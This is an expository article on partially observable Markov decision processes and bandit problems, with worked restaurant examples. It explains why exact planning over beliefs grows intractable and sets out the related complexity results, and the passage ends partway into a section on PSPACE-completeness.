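# Exploration and exploitation as a partially observable decision problem: why exact planning becomes intractable, and what this means for inferring preferences

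## How does a POMDP describe the choice between exploring and exploiting?

The exploration–exploitation problem arises when someone must choose repeatedly among options of unknown value and can learn an option's value only by choosing it. For example, a diner has two restaurants on her street. She has eaten at the first for years and knows that 55% of its meals are good. The second opened last week, and for all she knows it could be superb or dreadful. If this is her last evening in town, she should probably go to the place she knows. If she will live on the street for another ten years, one disappointing meal at the new place would matter little, while discovering that it is good would benefit her every week from then on.

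Exploiting means taking the option that looks best on present knowledge, while exploring means taking an option at least partly for what the agent will learn from it. *Efficient Methods for Near-Optimal Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Dimitrakakis, 2010) describes the difficulty as having to perform as well as possible while still learning. A doctor choosing between two treatments has this problem because the patients she learns from matter as much as later patients, whereas a student can finish revising before sitting the exam.

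Statisticians call the basic form of this problem the *bandit problem*, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each of $K$ options, or arms, pays out according to a fixed probability distribution that the agent does not know. At each step the agent pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Its goal is to maximize its total payout over all steps.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a much more general model of choice under uncertainty than the bandit, which is one of its special cases. The POMDP's appeal is that once the diner has written down what she believes about the new restaurant and how many evenings she has left, there is a definite best place to eat tonight, and finding it requires no separate bonus for curiosity.

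### States the agent can see, and states it cannot

A POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always knows the current state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP by four things: a set $S$ of states of the world, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

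The agent maximizes its expected total reward, usually over either a finite or an infinite horizon. With a finite horizon, it maximizes the expected sum of rewards over its remaining choices. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, it maximizes the expected value of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, which is like assuming that the process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. With a finite horizon, the best policy generally changes as time runs out. This matters a great deal for exploration, because the diner can't use what she learns on her last evening.

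A POMDP keeps all of this, but the agent can no longer see the state directly. Instead, it receives an observation from a set of possible observations. The observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. For example, a sensor might report the right one of two states 80% of the time. Another might give the same reading whatever the state, in which case the agent learns nothing from it.

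An agent in this position needs a memory. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows why with a two-state problem in which both states look identical. One action moves the agent out of the first state, the other moves it out of the second, and the agent gains $r$ whenever it moves and loses $r$ whenever it stays put. An agent that could see the state would gain $r$ every time, for a discounted total of 10 if $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that responds only to its latest observation always sees the same thing, so unless it randomizes, it must always take the same action. At best it moves once and then stays stuck, for a total of −8. Choosing actions by coin toss raises its expected total to 0. If it remembers its last action, it can alternate and collect at least 8.

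Remembering everything would work too, but the record grows without end. The POMDP literature uses a summary instead, the *belief*: a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden states. When the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each next state, based on the old belief and the possible transitions. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

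Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a row of four squares. The third is a goal that the agent recognizes on arrival; the other three look alike. The action "east" moves the agent east nine times in ten and west otherwise, and a wall at either end stops it. The agent starts with belief 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It tries "east" and does not see the goal. The move alone changes its beliefs for squares 1 to 4 to 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. Not seeing the goal rules out square 3, and rescaling gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second "east" without seeing the goal, the beliefs are 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is on square 4, against the east wall, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

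The belief can replace the full history because what happens next depends only on the current state and future actions. The history is therefore useful only as evidence about the current state, and the belief already captures all of that evidence. Two agents with the same belief but different histories face the same planning problem and should make the same plan. In statistical terms, the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history.

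A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, which the agent can always observe. After taking action $a$ with belief $b$, the agent observes $o$ with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$ and updates its belief accordingly. The reward is the average $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. But even a few hidden states give a continuum of beliefs, and the recursion that finds the best action has to account for all the beliefs the agent might reach.

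In this new MDP, an action that reduces the agent's uncertainty moves it to a belief state from which it can earn more reward. This is why Kaelbling and colleagues say there is no distinction in the framework between acting to change the world and acting to gain information. Nearly every action does some of both, and the planner values both effects by the reward it expects them to bring.

### The bandit as a POMDP

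In a Bernoulli bandit, each pull of arm $i$ succeeds with a fixed, unknown probability $p_i$ and otherwise fails. Its parts map onto a POMDP as follows.

| Part of the POMDP | In a Bernoulli bandit | For the diner |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The vector $(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ | How often each restaurant serves a good meal |
| Actions | Pull arm $1,\dots,K$ | Choose a restaurant |
| Transitions | The state never changes | Neither kitchen gets better or worse |
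| Observation | 1 or 0, with probability $p_i$ of a 1 | A good or a bad meal |
| Expected reward | $p_i$ | The chance of a good meal |
| Initial belief | A prior over the vector | What she thinks before her first visit |

The lecture slides *Bandit problems and RL "in the wild"* (MIT, 2025) begin with a version in which each $p_i$ can only be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, all equally likely at the start. After one success on arm $i$, the probabilities of these three values change from 1/3 each to 1/15, 1/3 and 3/5. With two arms there are nine hidden states, so this is an ordinary finite POMDP.

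Usually, though, $p_i$ may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a Beta distribution is then a convenient way to write the belief about one arm. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ makes every value of $p$ equally likely. Updating the belief only requires counting successes and failures, because by Bayes' rule a success multiplies the density by $p$, which raises $\alpha$ by one, and a failure multiplies it by $1-p$, which raises $\beta$ by one.

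Suppose the diner starts from Beta(1,1) and has a good meal, a bad one and another good one at the new restaurant. Her belief changes to Beta(2,1), then Beta(2,2), then Beta(3,2), and her probability that the next meal will be good goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2, and then to 3/5. Any other order of two good meals and one bad one would also have led to Beta(3,2), and the two parameters contain everything her visits have taught her about the restaurant.

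A single estimate of the new restaurant's chance of serving a good meal is not enough to make this choice. Suppose her belief about that chance is again Beta(1,1), with mean 0.50, and she knows the old restaurant serves a good meal with probability 0.55. If one evening remains, she should go to the old restaurant. If two remain, trying the new one first lowers her expected reward tonight by 0.05. But half the time the meal is good, her estimate rises to 2/3, and she goes back; otherwise she returns to the old restaurant. Her expected reward on the second evening is then ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55, or about 0.608, instead of 0.55. This gain of 0.058 is the *value of information* of the first visit, and it slightly exceeds the 0.05 she gives up, so she should explore.

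If her belief is instead Beta(2,2), her estimate for the new restaurant is still 1/2, but she has already had one good and one bad meal there, so another meal will move her estimate less, up to 3/5 or down to 2/5. The value of information falls to 0.025, which is too little to justify exploring. Her best choice changes, even though her estimate and the number of evenings are the same, because she has less left to learn about the restaurant.

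### What makes a bandit special

In a bandit problem, the agent can pull any arm at every step, and pulling one never makes another unavailable. The diner who eats at the old restaurant tonight can try the new one just as easily tomorrow. In most POMDPs, the agent must plan how to reach information as well as decide whether it is worth having. For example, a robot must travel to the far end of a building before it can read a sign there, and it may pass up rewards on the way or end up in a worse position.

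If the priors on the arms are independent, each pull gives information about only the arm pulled, so the bandit agent can also keep $K$ separate beliefs and update them one at a time. The corridor agent cannot keep a separate belief for each square, because evidence that it is not in square 2 makes it more likely to be in one of the others.

Sources disagree about what the state of a bandit problem is. The MIT slides call a bandit a single-state MDP with unknown rewards. Powell (2020), in *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, reports a tutorial that said bandits have no state variable at all, but his own view is that the belief is the state. The single-state description is true of the machine, since nothing physical changes from pull to pull. But a policy that ignored the belief could not learn, and finding the optimal policy requires treating the belief as the state that changes.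 Powell's description is therefore better for planning.

### What the model takes for granted

The guarantee that the best policy over beliefs is also the best policy in the world rests on strong assumptions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent has "a complete and correct model". They note that an agent in the belief MDP seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that the expected reward is real because the belief is computed from the true transition and observation functions, so its probabilities are correct. If the agent's functions are wrong, this no longer holds, and even an agent that plans perfectly can pursue rewards that do not exist.

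The model includes a prior, which is the distribution over hidden states that the agent starts with. Strictly, the prior is correct only if the world's hidden state is a random draw from that distribution. In the long run, a prior that includes the truth among the possibilities is often enough. Dimitrakakis notes that, under fairly lax conditions, beliefs then concentrate on the truth as data accumulate. If the prior excludes the truth, beliefs may go wrong.

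The three-value prior from the MIT slides shows how a diner can go wrong when her prior excludes the true success rate. Suppose the new restaurant's true rate is 0.7, but she considers only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A long run of meals, 70% of them good, fits 0.5 better than 0.9, because a rate of 0.9 makes so many bad meals very improbable. The more often she eats there, the surer she becomes that the rate is 0.5. If the old restaurant succeeded 60% of the time, she would eventually settle for it even though the new one is better, and her only mistake would be the prior.

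She must also know the rules. In the bandit above, she knows that the success rates are constant, that meals are independent of one another, and how many evenings she has. A POMDP can represent a kitchen that declines when the chef leaves, but only if she can say in advance how likely he is to leave and what happens when he does. She must also update her beliefs without error and forget nothing. For one restaurant, she only has to keep two counts, of good and bad meals, but if she remembers last week's bad meal better than last year's good one, her belief already differs from the one Bayes' rule prescribes.

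A second tradition does without the prior. It judges a policy by its *regret*, the expected shortfall against someone who knew the best arm from the start and always pulled it. Over $n$ pulls with payoffs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ this is

$$n\,\max_i p_i \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[x_1 + \dots + x_n\right].$$

In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) measures this quantity per toss and calls it the loss "due to ignorance". On each toss, a player chooses one of two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar if it lands heads. If she picks a coin at random and sticks to it, the loss can be as much as 50 cents a toss. If she keeps a coin after heads and switches after tails, the loss is at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. Robbins then describes a rule whose loss per toss shrinks to zero for any pair of coins. The player tests both coins at fixed times that become increasingly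 rare, and otherwise tosses the one with the higher proportion of heads so far.

Such a guarantee holds whatever the coins are, so a bad prior cannot invalidate it. But it doesn't determine which coin to toss now. Calculating expected utility requires a distribution over the possible coins, so, as Dimitrakakis points out, bounds that assume no distribution cannot identify the action with the highest expected utility. The POMDP can identify that action, but only by relying on the prior. Even its optimal policy usually has some regret, because regret is measured against a player who already knows the coins.

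### Where the model came from

The bandit problem is older than the POMDP. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, asked how to act on limited data before more arrives. He proposed using each of two treatments in proportion to the probability that it is the better one, starting from uniform priors and counting successes and failures, much as the diner does above. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the proposal and tried it out. Robbins posed the problem again in 1952 without citing him. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Robbins, counts bandits among the research areas he created, which seems a little generous because Thompson's work came first. Richard Bellman applied dynamic programming, the method of working backwards from the last step, to the sequential design of experiments in 1956, and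 Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, based a theory of controllers that improve with experience on it. The step from hidden states to beliefs came from control theory, where Spaan credits Stratonovich in 1960, Dynkin in 1965 and Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Operations researchers then developed the POMDP. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought it to researchers in artificial intelligence, and the same three gave a fuller account in 1998. They found the existing algorithms for computing optimal policies highly inefficient and devoted much of their work to a faster one.

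## How does an exact planner solve a small problem, and how fast does the work grow?

An exact planner works backwards from the last choice. It first computes the value of every possible belief on the diner's last evening. It then uses those values to compare her choices on the evening before, and repeats this step back to tonight.

Let $V_n(b)$ be the highest expected total reward that an agent with belief $b$ can obtain when $n$ choices remain, with $V_0(b)=0$. Then

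$$V_n(b)=\max_{a}\left[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})\right],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after action $a$ and observation $o$. The first sum is the expected reward of the action itself. The second sum runs over the observations that might follow, and averages the values of the beliefs they would lead to. This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for MDPs, with beliefs in place of states. The action that achieves the maximum at each belief is the optimal policy.

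If the problem has no last step, the planner has to choose one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total, so a 66-step plan is nearly as good as an endless one. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) therefore treats a finite-horizon policy as an approximation that improves as the horizon grows.

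### A sure arm and an unknown arm

A bandit with one unknown arm is small enough to solve by hand. Arm A gives a reward of $c$ on every pull. Arm B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the agent has a uniform prior over the probability of getting 1. The agent does not discount future rewards.

With one choice left, B's expected payoff is 1/2, so the agent should pull B if $c$ is below 1/2. The interesting values of $c$ lie between 1/2 and 2/3, where A looks better at the start but a single success with B would raise B's expected payoff to 2/3, above A's.

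With two choices left, pulling A first teaches the agent nothing, so it will pull A again and collect $2c$. If it pulls B first, it should stay with B after a success and go to A after a failure, as in the diner's two-evening problem. Its expected total is then

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\,c=\tfrac56+\tfrac{c}{2}.$$

This exceeds $2c$ when $c$ is below 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three choices left, the planner needs the values of two more beliefs, each with two choices remaining:

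- After one success, B's expected payoff is 2/3. If the agent pulls B again and it succeeds, the estimate rises to 3/4 and the agent stays. If B fails, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the agent goes to A. This is worth $\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34+\tfrac13c=\tfrac76+\tfrac{c}{3}$, which is more than it could get by pulling A next.
- After one failure, B's expected payoff is 1/3. Even a success on the next pull would only bring it back to 1/2, which is no better than A. The agent should therefore pull A twice, for $2c$.

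Pulling B first is thus worth

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac76+\tfrac{c}{3}\right)+\tfrac12\,(2c)=\tfrac{13}{12}+\tfrac{7c}{6}.$$

B is the better first pull as long as $c$ is below 13/22, or about 0.591. When $c$ is below 5/9, pulling A first only delays the pull of B, which is worse than starting with B. When $c$ is at least 5/9, an agent that pulls A first will keep pulling it and collect $3c$, which is less than the expected total from starting with B until $c$ reaches 13/22.

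Suppose $c$ is 0.58. Pulling B then lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.08, however many choices remain. With two choices left, a pull of B raises the expected reward of the last choice from 0.58 to 0.623, so the value of information is only 0.043 and the agent should take the sure payment. With three left, a pull of B raises the expected reward of the last two choices from 1.16 to 1.26, so the value of information is 0.10 and the agent should explore.

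| Choices left | Pull B if $c$ is below | Value of information at that $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |
| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 | 0.116 |

At each threshold, the value of information equals the immediate loss, $c-\tfrac12$. One more round of the same calculation gives the last row. The fractions show no obvious pattern, and the optimal policy can only be found by computing it. Jacko (2019) notes in *BinaryBandit* that statisticians have studied such problems for almost a century without finding a closed formula for the optimal finite-horizon design.

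For three choices, the planner had to evaluate B at six beliefs: one before any pull, two after one pull, and three after two pulls. For 100 choices it would have to evaluate B at 5,050 beliefs, which a computer can do easily. The amount of work becomes a problem when several arms are unknown.

### How many beliefs a bandit has

For $K$ Bernoulli arms with uniform priors, the agent's belief consists of $2K$ counts, the successes $s_i$ and failures $f_i$ on each arm. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in the *Dynamic-Programming Approach* section of their survey of reinforcement learning, use an equivalent table of how often the agent has pulled each arm and how often it succeeded. The expected payoff of arm $i$ is $\mu_i = (s_i+1)/(s_i+f_i+2)$.

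To value arm $i$ at a given belief, the planner looks up the stored values of the two beliefs that could follow, one with an extra success on that arm and one with an extra failure. It adds 1 to the value after a success, then averages the two results with weights $\mu_i$ and $1-\mu_i$. It does this for every arm and chooses the one with the highest value. Each belief takes only $2K$ lookups, so the total work depends almost entirely on the number of beliefs.

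With a horizon of $T$ pulls, the $2K$ counts can be any whole numbers from zero upwards whose sum is at most $T$. To count the possibilities, add one more count for the pulls still to come, so that the sum is exactly $T$. Each combination then corresponds to a row of $T$ dots, one per pull, divided into $2K+1$ groups by $2K$ bars. There are $T+2K$ positions in the row, and choosing which of them hold the bars fixes everything else. The number of beliefs is therefore

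$$\binom{T+2K}{2K}.$$

For one arm and two pulls, the formula gives 6 possible beliefs, which correspond to no pulls, one success, one failure, two successes, one of each, and two failures. This count includes the beliefs after the final pull, when the agent has nothing left to decide.

A planner that didn't store its results would do far more work, because it would follow every possible sequence of pulls and outcomes separately. Each step has $K$ possible pulls with two outcomes each, so there are $(2K)^T$ sequences over $T$ steps.

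| Arms | Beliefs, $T=100$ | Complete histories, $T=100$ | Memory at 8 bytes a belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 million | $1.6\times10^{60}$ | 37 megabytes |
| 3 | 1.7 billion | $6.5\times10^{77}$ | 14 gigabytes |
| 5 | $4.7\times10^{13}$ | $10^{100}$ | 375 terabytes |
| 10 | $2.9\times10^{22}$ | $1.3\times10^{130}$ | 240 billion terabytes |

The order of good and bad meals does not matter, so the planner can solve each set of counts once and reuse the answer for every history that leads to it. This greatly reduces the work, because after 100 visits a vast number of histories lead to each typical set of counts.

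With two arms, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 raises the number of beliefs from 4.6 million to 70 million, about $2^4$ times as many. For a fixed number of arms $K$, the count grows roughly as $T^{2K}$, a polynomial in the horizon $T$. Each additional arm raises the exponent by 2. At a horizon of 100, adding a third arm multiplies the number of beliefs by 371.

*Decomposition-Coordination Method for Finite Horizon Bandit Problems* (2021) describes the computing time as growing exponentially with the number of arms and the horizon. That is right if both grow together or if the planner does not merge histories, but it overstates the growth if the planner merges histories and only the number of arms or only the horizon grows. A problem with ten arms and ten pulls has about 30 million beliefs, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

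The estimates in the last column of the table are also a little pessimistic. A planner that only has to find the best first pull never needs to store the values of all beliefs at once, because the value of a belief after 60 pulls depends only on beliefs after 61. With three arms, at most 97 million beliefs share the same number of pulls, and storing their values takes less than a gigabyte. Pilarski, Pilarski and Varró (2021), in *Optimal Policy for Bernoulli Bandits*, report that organizing memory better makes it practical to compute exact policies for long horizons or many arms, which researchers generally consider infeasible. Better use of memory makes larger problems solvable, but the number of beliefs still grows just as fast, and no computer will store or visit the $10^{22}$ beliefs of the ten-arm problem.

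All these figures assume that a meal is either good or bad. If the diner instead rates each meal from one to five stars and has a suitable prior over the ratings, she needs five counts per restaurant. Two restaurants then need ten counts, as many as five restaurants with good-or-bad meals, so a 100-evening plan has the same number of beliefs, $4.7\times10^{13}$.

### Planning for every belief at once

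In a general POMDP the hidden state can change, so the planner can no longer always merge histories with the same totals. If the chef at the new restaurant may leave at any time, three good meals followed by three bad ones suggest that he has gone, while the reverse order suggests that a better chef has arrived. The planner therefore has to keep these two histories apart, even though each contains three good meals and three bad ones.

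A more ambitious version of the planning problem is to find the best action for every possible belief, not just for those reachable from one starting point. Beliefs form a continuum, so the planner cannot list their values in a table. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with finitely many steps left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the belief. A finite list of straight lines, or of planes when there are more than two states, therefore describes it exactly.

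Suppose the diner knows that the new restaurant is either superb, with 90% good meals, or poor, with 10%, and she thinks it is superb with probability $q$. The old restaurant still serves good meals 55% of the time. She has two evenings left. A complete plan tells her where to go first, where to go after a good meal and where to go after a bad one. Each of these three decisions has two options, so there are eight plans.

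| First evening | After a good meal | After a bad meal | Expected good meals if superb | If poor | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 1.10 | 1.10 | $q$ below 0.427 |
| Old | Old | New | 1.2575 | 0.8975 | never |
| Old | New | Old | 1.2925 | 0.8525 | never |
| Old | New | New | 1.45 | 0.65 | never |
| New | Old | Old | 1.45 | 0.65 | never |
| New | Old | New | 1.485 | 0.245 | never |
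| New | New | Old | 1.765 | 0.605 | $q$ from 0.427 to 0.920 |
| New | New | New | 1.80 | 0.20 | $q$ above 0.920 |

Each plan's expected number of good meals is a weighted average of the two figures in its row, with weights $q$ and $1-q$, so plotting it against $q$ gives a straight line. The diner picks whichever plan is best for her belief, so her optimal value at each $q$ is the height of the highest of the eight lines. Only three of the lines are ever highest, so the graph of her optimal value has three straight pieces and bends upwards at $q = 0.427$ and $q = 0.920$.

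With one evening left, she should try the new restaurant only if $q$ is above 0.5625. With two left, the threshold falls to 0.427. If she has two evenings left and $q$ is between these thresholds, she should try the new restaurant first, even though she expects a better meal at the old one, and return the next evening only if the first meal is good.

Spaan explains the upward bend by noting that an agent with less uncertainty can predict the future better and so make better decisions. Values therefore tend to be higher near the ends of the belief range. If $q$ is 1/2, the best plan gives the diner 1.185 good meals on average. If a friend told her the truth before the first evening, she would expect 1.10 or 1.80 with equal probability, an average of 1.45. Complete information would therefore be worth 0.265 good meals to her.

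The same structure survives every step of the Bellman recursion. Suppose that, with $n-1$ choices left, the value function is the highest of a set of linear functions. Each one belongs to a plan and has a vector $\alpha$, whose entry $\alpha(s)$ is the expected reward of following that plan from state $s$. Putting Bayes' rule into the second sum of the Bellman equation gives

$$\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,o})=\max_{\alpha}\sum_{s'}\alpha(s')\,O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

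The probability of the observation cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the term for each $\alpha$ is linear in $b$. Adding such terms and taking the highest total gives another function with a finite number of linear pieces.

The trouble is how many pieces the planner may need. To build a plan with $n$ choices, it selects a first action and then, for each possible observation, one of the plans with $n-1$ choices. If $N(n)$ is the number of vectors before it discards any, then

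$$N(1)=|A|,\qquad N(n)=|A|\,N(n-1)^{|O|}.$$

With three actions and two observations, $N$ is 3, 27, 2,187, 14,348,907 and about $6\times10^{14}$ for horizons of one to five steps. These are powers of three, with exponents 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31. The exponent is the number of places in the plan where the agent has to choose an action, and it roughly doubles with each extra step. Pineau and colleagues call this growth doubly exponential in the horizon, because the number of vectors has an exponent that itself grows exponentially.

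Planning from one known belief takes much less work. With three actions and two observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by six, so a four-step problem has $1+6+36+216=259$ points where the agent must choose an action. The Bellman recursion can find the best action at each point separately, without comparing all 14 million complete plans. But a problem with 20 steps has $6^{20}$, or almost $4\times10^{15}$, complete histories. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* says that making a policy a function of the full history works only if the history is short or the designer truncates it.

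### What pruning saves

The planner can delete most vectors without changing the value function, because their plans are not optimal for any belief. In the diner's problem, this removes five of the eight vectors. Deleting them also reduces the work in the next step. With two actions and two observations, the three remaining vectors lead to $2\times3^2=18$ candidates for a third evening, whereas all eight would have led to $2\times8^2=128$.

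To find the useless vectors, the planner has to compare each vector with all the others together, because a vector may be lower than the best of its competitors everywhere without being lower than any one of them everywhere. For example, going to the old restaurant first and the new one second is better than staying at the old one when $q$ is high, and better than always going to the new one when $q$ is low. But at every value of $q$, some other plan is better. To check one vector, the planner solves a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. According to Pineau and colleagues, this program has one variable for each hidden state and one constraint for each vector in the set.

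The simplest algorithm, which Spaan attributes to Monahan (1982), generates all $|A|N^{|O|}$ combinations and then prunes them. A later method, incremental pruning, combines the vectors for two observations, prunes the useless results, combines the remaining vectors with those for a third observation, prunes again, and repeats this for each remaining observation. It produces the same final set using smaller linear programs.

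How much pruning helps depends on the problem. The online tutorial *POMDPs for Dummies* notes that one can construct a problem in which every vector is useful for some belief, so pruning would add work without removing any vectors. Pineau and colleagues report that, in practice, the number of vectors often appears to grow only singly exponentially with clever pruning. That is much slower than in the worst case, but each additional step still multiplies the work.

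A large number of observations can make the exact method infeasible within a step or two. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003), in *Point-based value iteration*, tested an approximate planner on a game of laser tag in which a robot chases an opponent it cannot see until they are in the same place. The problem has 870 states, 5 actions and 30 observations. Starting from one vector per action, the formula gives $5\times5^{30}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, possible vectors for two steps. Pineau and colleagues put the number at more than $10^{20}$ for a single step of the exact algorithm before pruning, which is far too many vectors for a planner to generate and check.

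### A grid over beliefs

Instead of planning over all the continuous beliefs, a planner could round them. It could allow only probabilities in steps of 0.1, compute the value at each belief on this grid, and estimate the values in between. The result is no longer exact, but Pineau (2013) notes in *A POMDP Tutorial* that such methods have an error bound that depends on the grid's resolution.

To count the grid points, imagine dividing ten units of probability, each worth 0.1, among the hidden states. The same argument with dots and bars gives

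$$\binom{10+|S|-1}{|S|-1}.$$

| Hidden states | Grid points in steps of 0.1 | Grid points in steps of $1/\lvert S\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | 68,923,264,410 |

With 20 states, a grid in steps of 0.1 is very coarse, even though it has twenty million points. An agent that considers all 20 states equally likely gives each a probability of 0.05, and no grid point is close to this belief. The nearest points give 0.1 to ten of the states and 0 to the other ten, so the planner has to rule out half of the states the agent considers possible.

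To represent complete uncertainty, the grid needs steps no larger than $1/|S|$. The last column of the table shows the number of points with steps of this size. Once there are many states, each additional state nearly quadruples that number, so the grid grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. A grid with a fixed step of 0.1 grows more slowly only because its approximation gets worse.

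### Two curses, and several meanings of dimension

Writers on planning often attribute these numbers to the "curse of dimensionality", a phrase that goes back to Bellman, but they don't all mean the same dimensions. *Decomposition-Coordination Method for Finite Horizon Bandit Problems* applies it to growth with the number of arms and the horizon. The 2003 paper by Pineau and colleagues uses it for the number of hidden states. With $|S|$ states, a belief is a point in a space of $|S|-1$ dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to one.

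The number of hidden states alone is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. If a bandit's success rates can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many hidden states even with one arm. If each rate can take only three values, ten arms have $3^{10}$, or 59,049, hidden states. Yet the planner can solve a two-arm problem with 100 pulls quickly, because four counts are enough to describe every belief the agent can reach. The ten-arm problem is hard because it needs 20 counts.

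| What increases | What it does to exact planning |
|---|---|
| Arms in a Bernoulli bandit | Adds two counts to the belief for each arm |
| Hidden states | Adds a coordinate to every belief and vector |
| Possible observations | Adds a branch after every action and raises the power in the formula for $N(n)$ |
| Horizon | Adds a level of branches, though in a bandit many of these lead to the same belief |

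The number of distinct sequences of actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of steps, which Pineau and colleagues call the "curse of history". They argue that the two curses are related but can act separately. A problem with only a few states can have an unmanageable number of histories, and only a few histories may matter in a problem with many states.

They also argue that the number of histories is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of states. They report that in most problems, the number of distinct histories an exact algorithm maintains predicts its running time far better than the number of states does. Their evidence concerns value iteration, which computes $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on over all beliefs. It does not carry over to a grid, where the amount of computation depends directly on the number of states. But it fits the vector counts above, in which $|S|$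 does not appear. The number of states affects the length of each vector and the computation needed to prune it, while the actions, observations and steps determine how many vectors there may be.

Comparing belief updates with planning supports the same conclusion. Pineau and colleagues say that robots can easily update beliefs over a million states in real time, whereas exact planning appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the optimal policies rather than directly to the number of states. A planner has to allow for every observation the agent might receive, while a belief update processes only the one it actually received.

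If the agent could see the state, both problems would disappear. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) compare the two cases in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. If an MDP has at most $m$ states, $m$ actions and $m$ steps, dynamic programming takes time proportional to at most $m^4$, because the planner only averages over the possible next states for each step, state and action. In a POMDP of similar size, following the histories takes time exponential in the number of steps, while a fine enough grid instead takes space exponential in the number of states.

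## Is the difficulty proven, or only a failure of known algorithms?

Both of those methods take exponential time or memory, but that alone does not rule out a more efficient one. For POMDPs in general, there is strong evidence that no fast exact planner exists, because such a planner could also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. With an infinite horizon, some questions about policies have no algorithm at all.

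### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input grows. Planning becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether any policy has an expected total reward above some number, say 10. A planner that computes the optimal value can answer this immediately, so if the yes-or-no question is hard, computing the optimal value is hard too.

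The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk describe this in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* as guessing the answer and checking it. An example is finding true-or-false values for the variables that make a formula such as "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or $z$)" true. With 300 variables, checking one assignment is quick, but there are $2^{300}$ assignments, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

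PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because the computer can try every possible solution in turn and reuse the same memory. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE are different. But if P equaled PSPACE, it would also equal NP, so anyone who believes that P and NP differ must believe that P and PSPACE differ too.

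A problem is PSPACE-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to PSPACE. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) call PSPACE-hard problems "apparently not tractable". They contrast these with EXP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time and are certainly intractable, because P and EXP are proven to differ.

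### A POMDP that tests a formula

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partially. The problem is in P if the agent sees the state and NP-complete if it observes nothing. These results assume that the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the problem's description.

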